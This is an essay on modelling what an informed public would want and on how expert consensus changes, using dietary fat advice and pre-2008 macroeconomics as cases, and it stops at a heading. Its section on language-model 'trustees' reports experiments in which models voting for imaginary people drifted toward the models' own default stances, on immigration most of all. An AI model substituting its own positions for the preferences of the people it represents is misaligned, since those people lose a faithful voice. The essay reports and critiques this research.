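# Reversed expert consensus and the risk of fixing facts in AI models of informed preferences

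## Estimating what an informed public would want

An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and otherwise stayed the same. In the 1990s, political scientists began using opinion surveys and a statistical model to estimate the informed preferences of whole electorates. Some philosophers have since proposed that governments act on such estimates. Some researchers now try to produce the estimates with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

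Every estimate of what an informed public would want needs an answer key, a list of factual claims that count as correct. The key usually comes from expert consensus, which is broad agreement on a claim among people recognised as experts on it. This consensus may be wrong. It may also differ from the official position, which is what a government or international body states.

Experts sometimes reverse themselves, rejecting a claim they had accepted. This is a bigger change than narrowing the claim or reopening the question. A claim is a fixed fact if it is in an answer key with no date, no stated doubt and no procedure for changing it. After a reversal, a model that contains a fixed fact keeps estimating what people would want if they believed a claim that experts now reject. How much damage this does depends on how the model makes its estimate and what sort of claim the key contains.

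### Why anyone estimates informed preferences

The political scientist Althaus (2003), in *The Impact of Information Effects*, starts from an old disagreement about how to tell when people's opinions conflict with their interests. On one view, which he finds in Marx and Edmund Burke, an observer can identify a group's interests without asking its members, which lets the observer overrule all of them. On the other, which he finds in Rousseau, interests are inseparable from the wishes people express. Much of the case for referendums and opinion polls rests on this second view, but it accepts people's wishes even when they are based on a plain mistake.

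Informed preferences combine a person's own values with facts that come from somewhere else. Althaus quotes a demanding version from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. It requires perfect information, including the hindsight people would have if they could live out each choice before making it.

The practical reason to estimate what an informed public would want is that voters know little. The philosopher Jason Brennan, writing in the Los Angeles Times (2016), blames incentives rather than stupidity. Because a single vote almost never decides an election, most people sensibly don't study economics in order to vote well, just as they wouldn't study it for a 1 in 100 million chance of winning $10 million.

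### How the statistical method works

Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, describes the method that Althaus used. Interviewers ask a representative sample of people which policies they support. They also collect demographic details, such as education, income, age, race, gender, religion, occupation, region, party allegiance and union membership. Finally, they give a short quiz on politics, with questions such as who the Speaker of the House is, which party controls Congress, or whether the budget deficit has gone up.

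The analyst then fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. In its simplest form it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·k + c·x

where p is the probability that a person supports the policy, k is their quiz score, x stands for their demographic details, and the data determine a, b and c. The number that matters is b. It measures how far support rises or falls with knowledge among people who share a demographic profile.

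Next, the analyst raises each respondent's quiz score to the maximum, leaves everything else unchanged, and calculates the new probability of support. For example, a hypothetical respondent might have a 40% chance of supporting a policy at her actual score. If raising her score to the maximum adds 0.6 to her log-odds, her odds rise from 0.67 to about 1.21, and her probability rises to 55%. The probability stays the same for a respondent who already had full marks. The average of the new probabilities across the whole sample is the estimated informed support. The information effect is the difference between reported support and estimated informed support.

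The method compares more and less knowledgeable people with the same profile. It does not assign everyone the opinions of the top scorers, because high scorers are on average richer and better educated than the rest, and copying their opinions would copy their interests too. Larry Bartels, who published an early study of this kind in 1996, also let the effect of knowledge differ between groups, so that learning more could move rich and poor voters in opposite directions.

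Althaus found sizable information effects, averaging 6.5 percentage points for the public as a whole and 12.8 points for individuals across all his survey questions. The collective figure is lower because individual shifts in opposite directions cancel. The individual figure was 15.7 points on fiscal questions and 14.6 on abortion. The views of his simulated public did not closely match those of either American party. It was more dovish and more interventionist in foreign policy than the real public, less conservative on the environment and equal rights, and more conservative on morality and the limits of government.

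Full information would change election results less. Bartels estimated that in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, Democrats did almost two points better, and incumbents almost five points better, than they would have with a fully informed electorate, but the same candidate would have won every time. But in *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels puts individual voters' actual choices about halfway between their fully informed choices and a coin flip. Information can also shift votes in more directions when more parties are on the ballot, and a Swedish simulation that Ahlstrom-Vij cites found a likely change of outcome in two elections out of six.

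Ahlstrom-Vij's own example is the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He used the British Election Study's 2017 survey of 2,194 people, of whom 1,467 had complete answers. Reported support for Remain in his data was 49.4%. When he set every knowledge score to its maximum, support rose to 54.5%, an information effect of 5.1 points and enough to turn a narrow loss into a win. "Fully informed" here meant having the maximum score on four knowledge questions. The survey had six, but Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two because they were too easy to distinguish more informed respondents from less informed ones.

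He also checked how much the result depended on which variables the model held constant. Estimated informed support for Remain was 55.7% when he left out party identity and union membership, and 51.9% when he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes. The effect had the same direction in all three versions of the model, but its size ranged from 2.5 to 6.3 points.

Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave authoritarianism out of the model because what people learn early in life may affect whether they develop an authoritarian disposition. If so, holding it constant hides part of the effect of knowledge. But if the disposition comes first, and leads people both to follow politics less and to vote Leave, then omitting it attributes some of its effect to knowledge. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these possibilities. The philosopher David Estlund has raised a more general worry, that something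 nobody has thought to measure may be correlated with education and skew the result. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that critics should name the missing variable so that modellers can add it, and that a demand for certainty would also condemn every existing electoral system. This seems a fair defence of the method's legitimacy, but a weaker defence of the accuracy of any particular estimate.

### Oracles and deliberative polls

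Ahlstrom-Vij wants a modelled estimate to decide elections. Under what he calls modelled democracy, every citizen would complete an interview and a quiz instead of a ballot. Brennan had already outlined a nearly identical system, which he called "government by simulated oracle". Citizens state their policy preferences, take a test of basic political knowledge and disclose their demographics. A statistician then computes their "enlightened preferences", and the government enacts them.

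Brennan counts the oracle as a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Ahlstrom-Vij rejects the label, since nobody loses the vote. Brennan does see that somebody has to decide what counts as knowledge, and he suggests using the American citizenship exam or letting voters choose the test democratically. (The philosopher Julian Reiss has objected that social scientists agree on too little for such a scheme to rest on their knowledge.)

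The main alternative is to inform real people and then ask what they want. James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in 1988, and he and his partners have since run more than 150 polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants briefing materials with arguments on each side, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) covered a recent poll of Pennsylvania voters, who, according to Fishkin, "consistently depolarized" on issues that cable news treats as hopelessly partisan.

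Althaus doubts that a deliberative poll held over a long weekend can make anyone informed in the sense he cares about, because he thinks political knowledge includes habits of thought and background information that take far longer to build up. But participants in a deliberative poll can read the briefing booklet and decide not to believe it, an option that people in a simulation don't have.

### Where facts enter

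Later studies are very unlikely to change the correct answers to the classic political knowledge quiz. Its questions cover matters of record, such as which party controlled the House on the day of the interview, the powers of the Supreme Court, or the name of a foreign leader.

A reversal in expert consensus can still affect the estimates through the respondents. People who follow politics closely also pick up what experts are saying at the time, and their policy views reflect it. If the experts were wrong about something, the high scorers probably shared the error, and the regression would then treat it as an effect of being informed. But this influence is indirect, and new interviews would eventually remove it.

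This makes the quiz safer, but it measures relevant knowledge only by proxy. Someone who can name the Chief Justice probably knows other things too, and Ahlstrom-Vij cites evidence that political knowledge is general enough for the exact choice of questions not to matter much. But Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, combined surveys with randomised experiments and found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, changed people's policy views in ways that general knowledge scores did not adequately capture. If Gilens is right, the answer key should also include facts that bear on each policy.

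Crime rates and budget shares are descriptive facts, which statistical agencies occasionally revise but seldom reverse. The risk of treating facts as fixed begins with causal claims, such as how a tariff affects wages or how a food affects the heart. These claims bear most directly on what people should want from a policy, and experts sometimes retract them.

The proposals easily slide towards causal claims. Brennan complains that voters would fail an economics course, but his sample quiz items are the unemployment rate and the party in control of Congress. In *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, López-Guerra explicitly includes causal claims in what voters are told. He would choose a small electorate by lot and inform it before it votes, partly by having fifty randomly selected economics professors score each candidate's economic policies. His model is a panel of economists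 who assessed the 2017 Republican tax reform in the United States, of whom only 2%, weighted by confidence, agreed that it would promote growth. López-Guerra argues that voters don't need to understand why the experts think so, any more than a parent must become a neurologist to decide on a child's brain surgery. He may well be right about the voters, but his scheme would also feed whatever the fifty professors believe that year directly into the vote.

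Even Ahlstrom-Vij, whose quiz contains no causal claims, uses one to defend the idea. His main example is a person who supports an immigration cut because they believe the cut will help the economy, then learns that immigration tends to help the economy and regrets the choice. He argues that the regret shows the informed preference was the real one all along.

### Delegates and trustees

With a language model, there may be no written answer key. If someone asks a model which policy would be best for a given person, it has to draw on claims in its training data about the effects of policies, and those claims serve as the key even though nobody has listed them. An experiment in *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter.

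In political theory, a delegate votes as constituents would vote, while a trustee votes as the trustee thinks best for them, which is what Edmund Burke promised the electors of Bristol in 1774. Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). They used five policy proposals on topics where they judged expert consensus to be well established (cutting carbon emissions, the safety of genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination) and ten on contested topics, including the minimum wage, abortion, immigration and universal health care. Each proposal also had a second version, worded so that a yes meant the opposite.

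In the delegate condition, four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) simply predicted how each imaginary person would vote. In the trustee condition the models instead scored, from 0 to 100, how well off the person would be if the proposal passed and if it failed. The researchers collected these scores in two ways. One set of prompts produced a score for each of six five-year periods, which the researchers added up with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1:

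U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + … + δ⁵u₅

Another set produced one short-term and one long-term score, which they combined with a weight w on the short term:

U = w·u(short) + (1 − w)·u(long)

The trustee's vote is yes if U is higher for passing than for failing.

One of their examples shows that changing the weight can reverse the trustee's vote even when nothing about the voter changes. Maria is an imaginary Republican manager who cares for elderly parents. As her delegate, a Claude model predicted she would vote no on universal health care, citing her fiscal conservatism. As her trustee, it scored passage at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and failure at 75 and 50. If w is the weight on the short term, the formula gives passage 70 − 15w and failure 50 + 25w. The trustee therefore votes yes when the short term gets less than half the weight and no when it gets more.

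The researchers also asked each model for its default stance, without a biography. In all four models, a trustee weighted towards the long term moved the votes on contested proposals towards the model's own default.

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
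| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The difference was starkest on immigration, where average support across the models for increasing it rose from 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees. When the proposal was reworded to limit immigration, opposition rose from about 70% to about 88%, so the shift was not merely a habit of saying yes. Votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles changed most. On contested proposals, 19% of these votes matched the model's default with delegates, compared with nearly 62% with trustees. For Democratic profiles, the share fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

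On the consensus topics, the trustees moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and agreement with the experts among Republican profiles rose from 68% to 87%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which as a trustee favoured keeping tariffs low but also, for 97% of the profiles, favoured raising them. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to give stable scores.

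The paper presents these results as a trade-off, with better-informed votes where experts agree and more bias where they don't. The evidence for this is weaker than it suggests, because on the consensus topics the models' default stances matched the experts in 39 answers out of 40. When a trustee moved towards the consensus, it was therefore also moving towards its own default, as it did on immigration, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require topics on which the model's default differs from the experts' current view. Topics on which experts have recently reversed their view would be the obvious candidates.

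Fulay and colleagues defined a better vote as one closer to "what experts currently consider the most reasonable positions", and they warn that this consensus can shift. Maria is also not a real person, so no one can ask her whether the trustee served her well.

### Tests with newer models

The four models are now several generations old. Later studies have mostly asked a more basic question: whether a language model can stand in for citizens at all. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, against Korean survey data. When GPT-6-sol played 640 imaginary citizens answering eight policy questions, the simulated answers differed from the real ones by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position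 more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 and backwards in 51.

Their second test comes closer to measuring the effect of information. In 2017 a South Korean deliberative poll considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents per model from the records of real respondents, gave them short summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate. In five of the six models, support for resuming fell among the agents simulating the real panel after they read the summaries, by as much as 28 points, whereas it had risen in the real panel. After the debates, all six models produced a majority for halting construction.

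The models gave the real outcome when asked directly, and using a fictional plant name to hide it made little difference. The summaries were much less detailed than what the panel received, so this isn't a clean test of the effect of information. Still, it is the closest thing to a check of simulated learning against real learning, and the simulation got the direction of the effect wrong.

Results are better when a model only has to reproduce people's own answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on AI delegates, found that model predictions improved estimates of collective preferences when the sample of real answers was small. Giving people voting advice is harder. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of a sample of German voters. A model built on expert judgements recommended it to 20%, and 15%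 said they had voted for it. So a newer model does not always lean in the liberal direction that Fulay and colleagues saw, and its recommendations may also differ from those based on expert judgements.

### Three meanings of "informed"

People who write about informed preferences use the word "informed" in at least three senses, often without saying which.

The most demanding standard for being informed is knowing the truth. The philosopher Peter Railton identifies a person's good with what that same person, given full and vivid knowledge of their situation, would want for their actual self. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would wish for if, among other things, we "knew more". Mansbridge's perfect information is also a standard of this kind. None of the three defines being informed as believing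 what most experts currently believe.

A more modest standard is knowing the best current evidence. Someone who meets it can still be wrong if that evidence is misleading. They can also disagree with most experts, who may need years to take account of a good new trial.

The third standard is accepting current expert consensus. It is the easiest to apply, because a modeller can look the consensus up, and Fulay and colleagues used it to score their votes. It is also the only one of the three that depends on what experts say at the time.

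The standards of truth, evidence and consensus lead to different judgments when experts reverse their view. Suppose a model assumes that some food causes heart disease and estimates that an informed public would want to tax it, but experts later correctly reject the claim. By the standard of truth, the estimate was wrong from the start. By the standard of evidence, it may have been reasonable when the modeller made it, but it needed revision once the evidence changed, possibly well before the experts changed their minds. By the standard of consensus, the old and new estimates are each correct for their own date, so the public's informed preference changed as soon as the consensus did, although neither the food nor anybody's values had changed.

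Hardly anyone would defend that last result as an account of what people really want, and Ahlstrom-Vij's argument from regret can't support it either. The voter in his example regrets backing the immigration cut because the belief behind it was false. If the correction had been wrong instead, the voter would have had nothing to regret.

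## Stating the claim precisely: dietary fat advice since 1977

People who distrust expert consensus often bring up dietary fat. The popular version of the story, in which experts warned for decades that fat causes heart disease and then discovered they were wrong, is inaccurate. If it were accurate, a modeller could easily correct an answer key by changing the entry "fat is bad for the heart" from true to false.

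But the experts gave at least four pieces of advice, and each rested on its own claim. They told people to eat less fat overall, less cholesterol, and less saturated fat, which is plentiful in butter, beef fat and coconut oil. They also told people to replace saturated fat with unsaturated fat, which is plentiful in fish, nuts and most plant oils. Experts have since rejected the claim about total fat, narrowed the claim about cholesterol, and reopened debate about part of the claim about saturated fat. Most still accept the claim about replacement, though the US government's latest guidelines partly depart from it.

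### How the advice began

Much of the early support came from comparing populations. In the Seven Countries Study, the American physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues found more coronary heart disease in groups of men who ate more saturated fat. Total fat intake predicted the disease less well. The men of Crete, for example, ate a lot of fat, mostly olive oil, but had little heart disease. The study couldn't establish that saturated fat caused the disease, because the populations differed in many other ways.

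*The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, an evidence report from the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives the American Heart Association (AHA), a medical charity, a large role in its history of dietary fat advice. From 1961 the AHA advised Americans to eat less total fat, saturated fat and cholesterol, and to replace animal fats with oils rich in polyunsaturated fat, one of the two main kinds of unsaturated fat. In 1968 it raised its limit on total fat to 40% of calories to allow for more of these oils. So eating less fat and eating different fat were already separate aims, and they partly conflicted.

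In its 1977 *Dietary Goals for the United States*, a Senate committee advised Americans to eat less fat. In 1980 HHS and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued the first Dietary Guidelines for Americans, which they have revised every five years since. Through 2000, the federal advice was to cut total fat, saturated fat and cholesterol.

Randomised trials gave this advice little support at the time. *Revisiting the Evidence Underlying Dietary Recommendations on Saturated Fats and Cardiovascular Disease* (Mansfeldt, Abodi and colleagues, 2026) brings together 31 earlier publications, one of which pooled six trials to see what the evidence supported when the first guidelines were introduced. People assigned to eat less fat died of coronary disease at 0.99 times the rate of the others. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 0.78 to 1.25, so the results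 were compatible with anything from a 22% fall in coronary deaths to a 25% rise, including no effect.

Treating the four claims as a single message also did harm. In 1993 the Food and Drug Administration authorised health claims for foods low in saturated fat and cholesterol. Butter and whole milk did not qualify, but margarine made from partially hydrogenated vegetable oil could carry the label "cholesterol free". That margarine contained trans fat, and in 2002 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that people should eat as little industrial trans fat as possible. A 2024 analysis of cohort studies, which follow people without assigning their diets, linked replacing trans fat with saturated fat to 13% lower mortality. A 1993 quiz that marked "margarine is better for the heart than butter" as true would have been wrong about much of the margarine then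 on sale.

### Total fat and cholesterol

The biggest test of low-fat advice was the Women's Health Initiative diet trial. It included tens of thousands of women, several times as many as any other trial in the recent reviews. Researchers designed it to test whether a low-fat diet prevents breast cancer, but they also tracked heart disease. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review study looking at saturated fat intake*, Tom Sanders, an emeritus professor of nutrition at King's College London, considers it the only trial large enough to detect an effect in people at average risk, and it showed no benefit for cardiovascular deaths.

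Smaller trials had similar results. A 2009 review that Mansfeldt and colleagues include pooled trials of cutting total fat and found a ratio of 1.00 for coronary deaths (0.80 to 1.24) and 0.93 for new coronary disease (0.84 to 1.04). In 2015 the federal guidelines stopped stressing total fat. *2026 Dietary Guidance to Improve Cardiovascular Health* (Lichtenstein, Khera and colleagues, 2026), written for the AHA, lists nine features of a heart-healthy diet, and none is a limit on total fat. This is a full reversal, because experts used to accept that cutting fat in general protects the heart and no longer do.

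The 2015 guidelines also dropped the numerical limit on dietary cholesterol, but expert views changed less on this point. Lichtenstein and colleagues write that dietary cholesterol is "no longer a primary target" for most people. They accept moderate egg consumption but note that heart-healthy diets are still low in fatty meat and other cholesterol-rich foods. The old claim now covers fewer people and matters less for them.

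The word "cholesterol" is also confusing because it can refer to cholesterol in food or in blood. The same AHA statement describes low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, as a cause of cardiovascular disease. Someone who hears that experts changed their minds about cholesterol might stop worrying about a high blood cholesterol result, but the change concerned cholesterol in food. An answer key with the entry "cholesterol is bad for the heart" could lead to the same mistake because it doesn't distinguish between the two.

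### Saturated fat

Federal guidelines still advise keeping saturated fat below 10% of calories, and the American Heart Association prefers 6%. Whether trials support a limit depends on how one interprets a small set of pooled results. The best-known review is a 2020 one from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It included only randomised trials that lasted at least two years and did not change other habits at the same time (Bell and Culp, *Reduction in Saturated Fat Intake for Cardiovascular Disease*). Two more reviews followed in 2025, *Saturated Fat Restriction for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* (Yamada, Shirai and colleagues) and *Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake* (Steen, Klatt and colleagues).

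| Review | Trials | People | Heart outcome: risk ratio (95% interval) | Death from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, 2020 | 15 | 56,675 | All cardiovascular events: 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 0.96 (0.90–1.03) |
| Yamada and colleagues | 9 | 13,532 | Heart attacks: 0.85 (0.71–1.02) | 1.01 (0.89–1.14) |
| Steen and colleagues | 17 | 66,337 | Non-fatal heart attacks: 0.86 (0.70–1.06) | 0.96 (0.88–1.06) |

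The three reviews' estimates for heart outcomes are nearly the same, at 14% to 17% fewer events, and none of the reviews found a clear effect on deaths. The main difference is that Cochrane's interval stops just short of 1 while the other two just cross it, although the headlines gave the impression that the evidence had swung back and forth. The outcomes are not identical, and the reviews share many trials, so their agreement doesn't amount to three independent confirmations. An answer key that recorded the estimate and its interval would have needed little editing between 2020 and 2025, while one that recorded only "proven" or "not proven" might have had to be reversed.

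Mansfeldt and colleagues find several weaknesses in the Cochrane result. It was the only significant one among nine outcomes chosen in advance, and it combined a broad mix of cardiovascular events. It was no longer significant when the reviewers kept only the trials in which people actually ate less saturated fat. However, trials that lowered blood cholesterol more also prevented more events, as one would expect if the effect were real.

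Steen and colleagues state who benefits, which an answer key needs to include. They count a reduction as important if it prevents at least 5 deaths, or 10 non-fatal events, per 1,000 people over five years. If cutting saturated fat lowers the risk of a heart attack by 14%, it prevents about 3 heart attacks over five years in a group of 1,000 people where 20 would otherwise have one, and 14 in a group where 100 would. Only the second group passes the threshold. The review accordingly finds, with low to moderate certainty, little or no benefit over five years for people at low risk and possibly important benefits for people at high risk.

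Nita Forouhi, an epidemiologist at Cambridge, objects in the Science Media Centre roundup that five years may be too short to see a difference in low-risk people. She also objects to including the Women's Health Initiative, because its low-fat diet cut saturated fat only modestly, cut unsaturated fat by at least as much, and replaced both with carbohydrate. Sanders points out that most of the trials date from the 1960s and 1970s, when people got 18–20% of their calories from saturated fat, compared with 11–13% now. He defends the advice, arguing that eating less saturated fat lowers the whole population's cholesterol and accounts for part of the fall in British cholesterol levels before statins became common.

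The strongest official statement of the critics' case is the HHS evidence report, which concludes that half a century of research "has not confirmed" a benefit from going below 10%. Mansfeldt and colleagues say only that one may reasonably question a universal limit. Observational data on the 10% limit are mixed. In one 2022 review of cohort studies, people above the limit had the same rate of coronary disease as people below it (ratio 1.00, interval 0.87 to 1.14) but a higher death rate (ratio 1.09, interval 1.01 to 1.18).

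Cardiologists' organisations still recommend the limit on saturated fat, and the pooled trials suggest some benefit, so none of this amounts to a reversal. The critics have reopened the narrower question of whether eating less saturated fat helps regardless of what people eat instead.

### Replacing saturated fat

The effect of eating less saturated fat seems to depend heavily on what replaces it. A pooled analysis of 11 cohort studies with 344,696 participants estimated what happens when 5% of total calories come from another nutrient instead of saturated fat. With polyunsaturated fat as the replacement, coronary disease was 13% less common and coronary deaths 26% less common. With carbohydrate, coronary disease was 7% more common. These results can't rule out that people who switched to vegetable oil, as doctors advised, also followed the doctors' other advice.

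Steen and colleagues also found 25% fewer non-fatal heart attacks when polyunsaturated fat replaced saturated fat, although the interval (0.58 to 0.99) barely excludes no effect. The American College of Cardiology's *Reducing Saturated Fat May Reduce Mortality, NFMI, Stroke in High-Risk Individuals* (2026) reports that, of the 17 trials in the review, eleven mainly used polyunsaturated fat as the replacement, four used carbohydrate and one used monounsaturated fat, the main fat in olive oil. An average over all 17 combines these replacements, so it is of little use to most people changing their diet, who have to choose a particular one.

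The main evidence against replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat comes from old trials that researchers published in full only decades later. The Minnesota Coronary Experiment, which ran from 1968 to 1973, tested replacing saturated fat with vegetable oil rich in linoleic acid, the most common polyunsaturated fat. In 2016 Christopher Ramsden and colleagues analyzed recovered data from the trial and found that the diet lowered cholesterol but did not reduce deaths as expected. They then pooled five trials of this kind, with 10,808 participants, and found a ratio of 1.13 for coronary deaths (0.83 to 1.54) and 1.07 for all deaths (0.90 to 1.27). Recovered data from a similar trial in Sydney showed more deaths in the group given safflower oil.

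HHS argues that these missing results made early reviews too favourable, and that some of the favourable trials tested more than a change of fat. In the Oslo Diet Heart Study, for example, the comparison group got about a quarter of its calories from hydrogenated margarines. The treatment group gave those up, received sardines canned in cod liver oil, and was told to eat more fruit and vegetables. HHS finds no benefit when it leaves out trials like this.

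The point about Oslo is good, and publication bias is a serious problem. But the intervals in Ramsden's pooled analysis are wide, and HHS itself grades the certainty of the trial evidence on coronary events as "very low". Ramsden also compiled the data for the HHS report, so the two sources are not independent. The case against replacement is therefore stronger for deaths, where no review has found a clear benefit, than for heart attacks.

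Defenders rely on a chain of evidence rather than a single decisive trial. Trials consistently show that replacing saturated fat with unsaturated fat lowers LDL cholesterol, and other research shows that LDL causes arterial disease. Lichtenstein and colleagues report "strong" evidence that replacing butter with plant oils lowers LDL, but "limited" evidence that it lowers rates of cardiovascular disease and death. Mansfeldt and colleagues doubt that modest changes in LDL from diet always reduce disease, but they too conclude that replacement with polyunsaturated fat has the most consistent support of any advice on saturated fat. Their conclusion carries some weight because one of them, Nina Teicholz, is a critic of the consensus. She has written about its "unmaking" and directs the Nutrition Coalition, which paid for part of the review.

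### The 2025–2030 guidelines

In January 2026 the US government published HHS and USDA's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*. Food Tank's *New Dietary Guidelines Focus on Reducing Processed Foods and Promoting Whole Foods* (2026) reports that health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said at the launch, "We are ending the war on saturated fats." But the guidelines keep the 10% limit on saturated fat. They now recommend full-fat dairy, in three servings a day on a 2,000-calorie diet. For cooking, they put olive oil first but list butter and beef tallow as "other options".

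The government's scientific advisory committee had instead recommended that people keep saturated fat below 10% "by replacing it with unsaturated fat", choose low-fat or fat-free dairy, and use vegetable oil in place of butter. HHS records that it rejected the last two recommendations and implemented the first in part. It kept the limit but dropped much of the advice on replacement, even though the evidence for replacement is stronger.

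HHS's guidelines advise staying below 10%, but its evidence report finds no support in trials for doing so. A modeller who copies "the official position" into an answer key could therefore defend either answer.

Specialists in heart disease and blood fats object mainly to the butter and tallow. In the American College of Cardiology's *How Do the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans Measure Up* (2026), a work group concludes that the evidence does not support promoting either. Carol Kirkpatrick explained the National Lipid Association's view to Halpern (2026) in *Butter, Beef Tallow, and LDL*. In studies comparing cooking fats, butter raised LDL the most, and tallow raised it less than butter but more than plant oil. The association agrees with most of the new guidelines, but its own advice for people who already have heart disease or raised risk is to cook with plant oils.

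The cardiologists also warn that people who follow the new food advice will exceed the 10% limit. On 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams of saturated fat. Three cups of whole milk contain about 14 grams and a tablespoon of butter about 7, which leaves almost nothing for meat, eggs or cheese.

The health effects of full-fat dairy are less settled than those of butter. The American College of Cardiology work group notes that studies have not linked dairy foods to higher cardiovascular risk, and that fat in milk, yoghurt or cheese may act differently from fat in butter or red meat. Lichtenstein and colleagues still recommend low-fat dairy, but as the "prudent" choice while the debate continues.

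Loose descriptions of the advice hide much of this disagreement. After the AHA issued its own guidance in March, an HHS spokesman told Scientific American for *Eat More Plant-Based Protein Instead of Meat, Top Heart Health Body Says* that the two agree "on the major issues: eat real food, avoid highly processed food". They do agree on that, but they disagree on which fats to cook with.

### Four quiz items instead of one

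The entry "fat is bad for the heart" leaves out which fat is meant, what it is compared with, whom it affects, and how the harm is measured. Adding those details splits the entry into separate questions, each with a dated answer that someone can check.

| Item | Answer in 1980 | Answer in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting total fat, whatever replaces it, lowers the risk of coronary disease. | True | False | Reversed; guidelines changed in 2015 |
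| For most adults, eating less cholesterol is one of the main ways to protect the heart. | True | False | Narrowed; guidelines changed in 2015 |
| Keeping saturated fat below 10% of calories lowers the risk of coronary disease, whatever replaces it. | True | Open, so not scored | Reopened; limit still official |
| Replacing butter with unsaturated plant oil lowers LDL cholesterol. | True | True | No change |

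An answer key that followed the guidelines would have marked some respondents down unfairly. It would have marked someone who had read the 2009 review of low-fat trials and answered "false" to the item on total fat wrong until 2015. Today it would mark down someone who learned the old advice at school and still answers "true". On the 10% limit, a key that accepts only one answer penalises people who know the trials well. The answer to the item on butter and plant oil has not changed since 1977.

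With only the vague entry, a modeller who hears that "the consensus on fat was reversed" will probably change the answer to false. That corrects the mistake about total fat but creates a new one about butter. If the model then estimates what an informed public would want school canteens to cook with, it will count people who know that plant oil lowers LDL as misinformed and underestimate support for replacing tallow with oil. The vague entry would also have given a confident answer on whether schools should serve whole milk. None of the four items settles that question, because the evidence on dairy fat is separate and still unclear.

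The safest item in the table is precise, but it is about a blood test, and voters presumably care about heart attacks and how long they live. An item saying that replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat prevents heart attacks would be more useful to them, but the evidence for it is weaker, and marking it simply "true" would hide that. Such an item should include the estimate of 25% fewer non-fatal heart attacks and its interval, from 42% fewer to 1% fewer.

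## Checking whose agreement counts: macroeconomics before 2008

An answer key can state a claim precisely and still be wrong, because the experts who agree on it may all be making the same mistake. This happened in macroeconomics, the study of growth, inflation and unemployment in whole economies. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, many leading macroeconomists believed that rich economies had become much safer. They came from rival schools and different political parties, and they had decades of data. A modeller who only counted how many experts agreed would have had little reason to doubt them.

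### What leading economists said

Macroeconomics began as a response to the Great Depression. In *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association in January 2003, the Nobel laureate Robert Lucas said that the field's "central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes".

He concluded that governments had little left to gain from smoothing out booms and slumps. To show this, he asked what share of their consumption people would give up to be rid of all its ups and downs. His answer was

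λ = ½γσ²

where λ is that share, γ measures how much people dislike risk, and σ is the standard deviation of (log) consumption around its trend. American data for 1947–2001 gave σ = 0.032. With γ = 1, λ is about 0.0005, or one-twentieth of 1%. Lucas thought that tax and spending reforms might be worth a hundred times more.

A year later Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave the best-known account of the calm in *The Great Moderation* (Bernanke, 2004). He reported that quarterly output growth had varied half as much since the mid-1980s as before, and inflation about a third as much. He credited much of this to better monetary policy. This made him "optimistic for the future", since he was confident that central bankers would not forget the lessons of the 1970s.

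In *The State of Macro*, Olivier Blanchard (2008), then at MIT, wrote that macroeconomics had looked like a battlefield after the 1970s but that economists now largely shared one vision of why economies fluctuate. He acknowledged some "extremism, herding, and fashion", but concluded that "the state of macro is good". The paper came out in August 2008, a month before Lehman Brothers failed. Blanchard noted in a footnote that the turmoil in financial markets had not yet made economic activity more volatile.

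The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system, took a similar official position. Banks had begun using securities and contracts called credit derivatives to sell the risk that their borrowers would default. The IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006) reports that the Fund's executive directors agreed that spreading this risk had made banks and the whole system "more resilient and stable". The IMF's *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report* (2006), from April of that year, records a statement that the near-term outlook for stability was "as good as it gets".

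### What they got right

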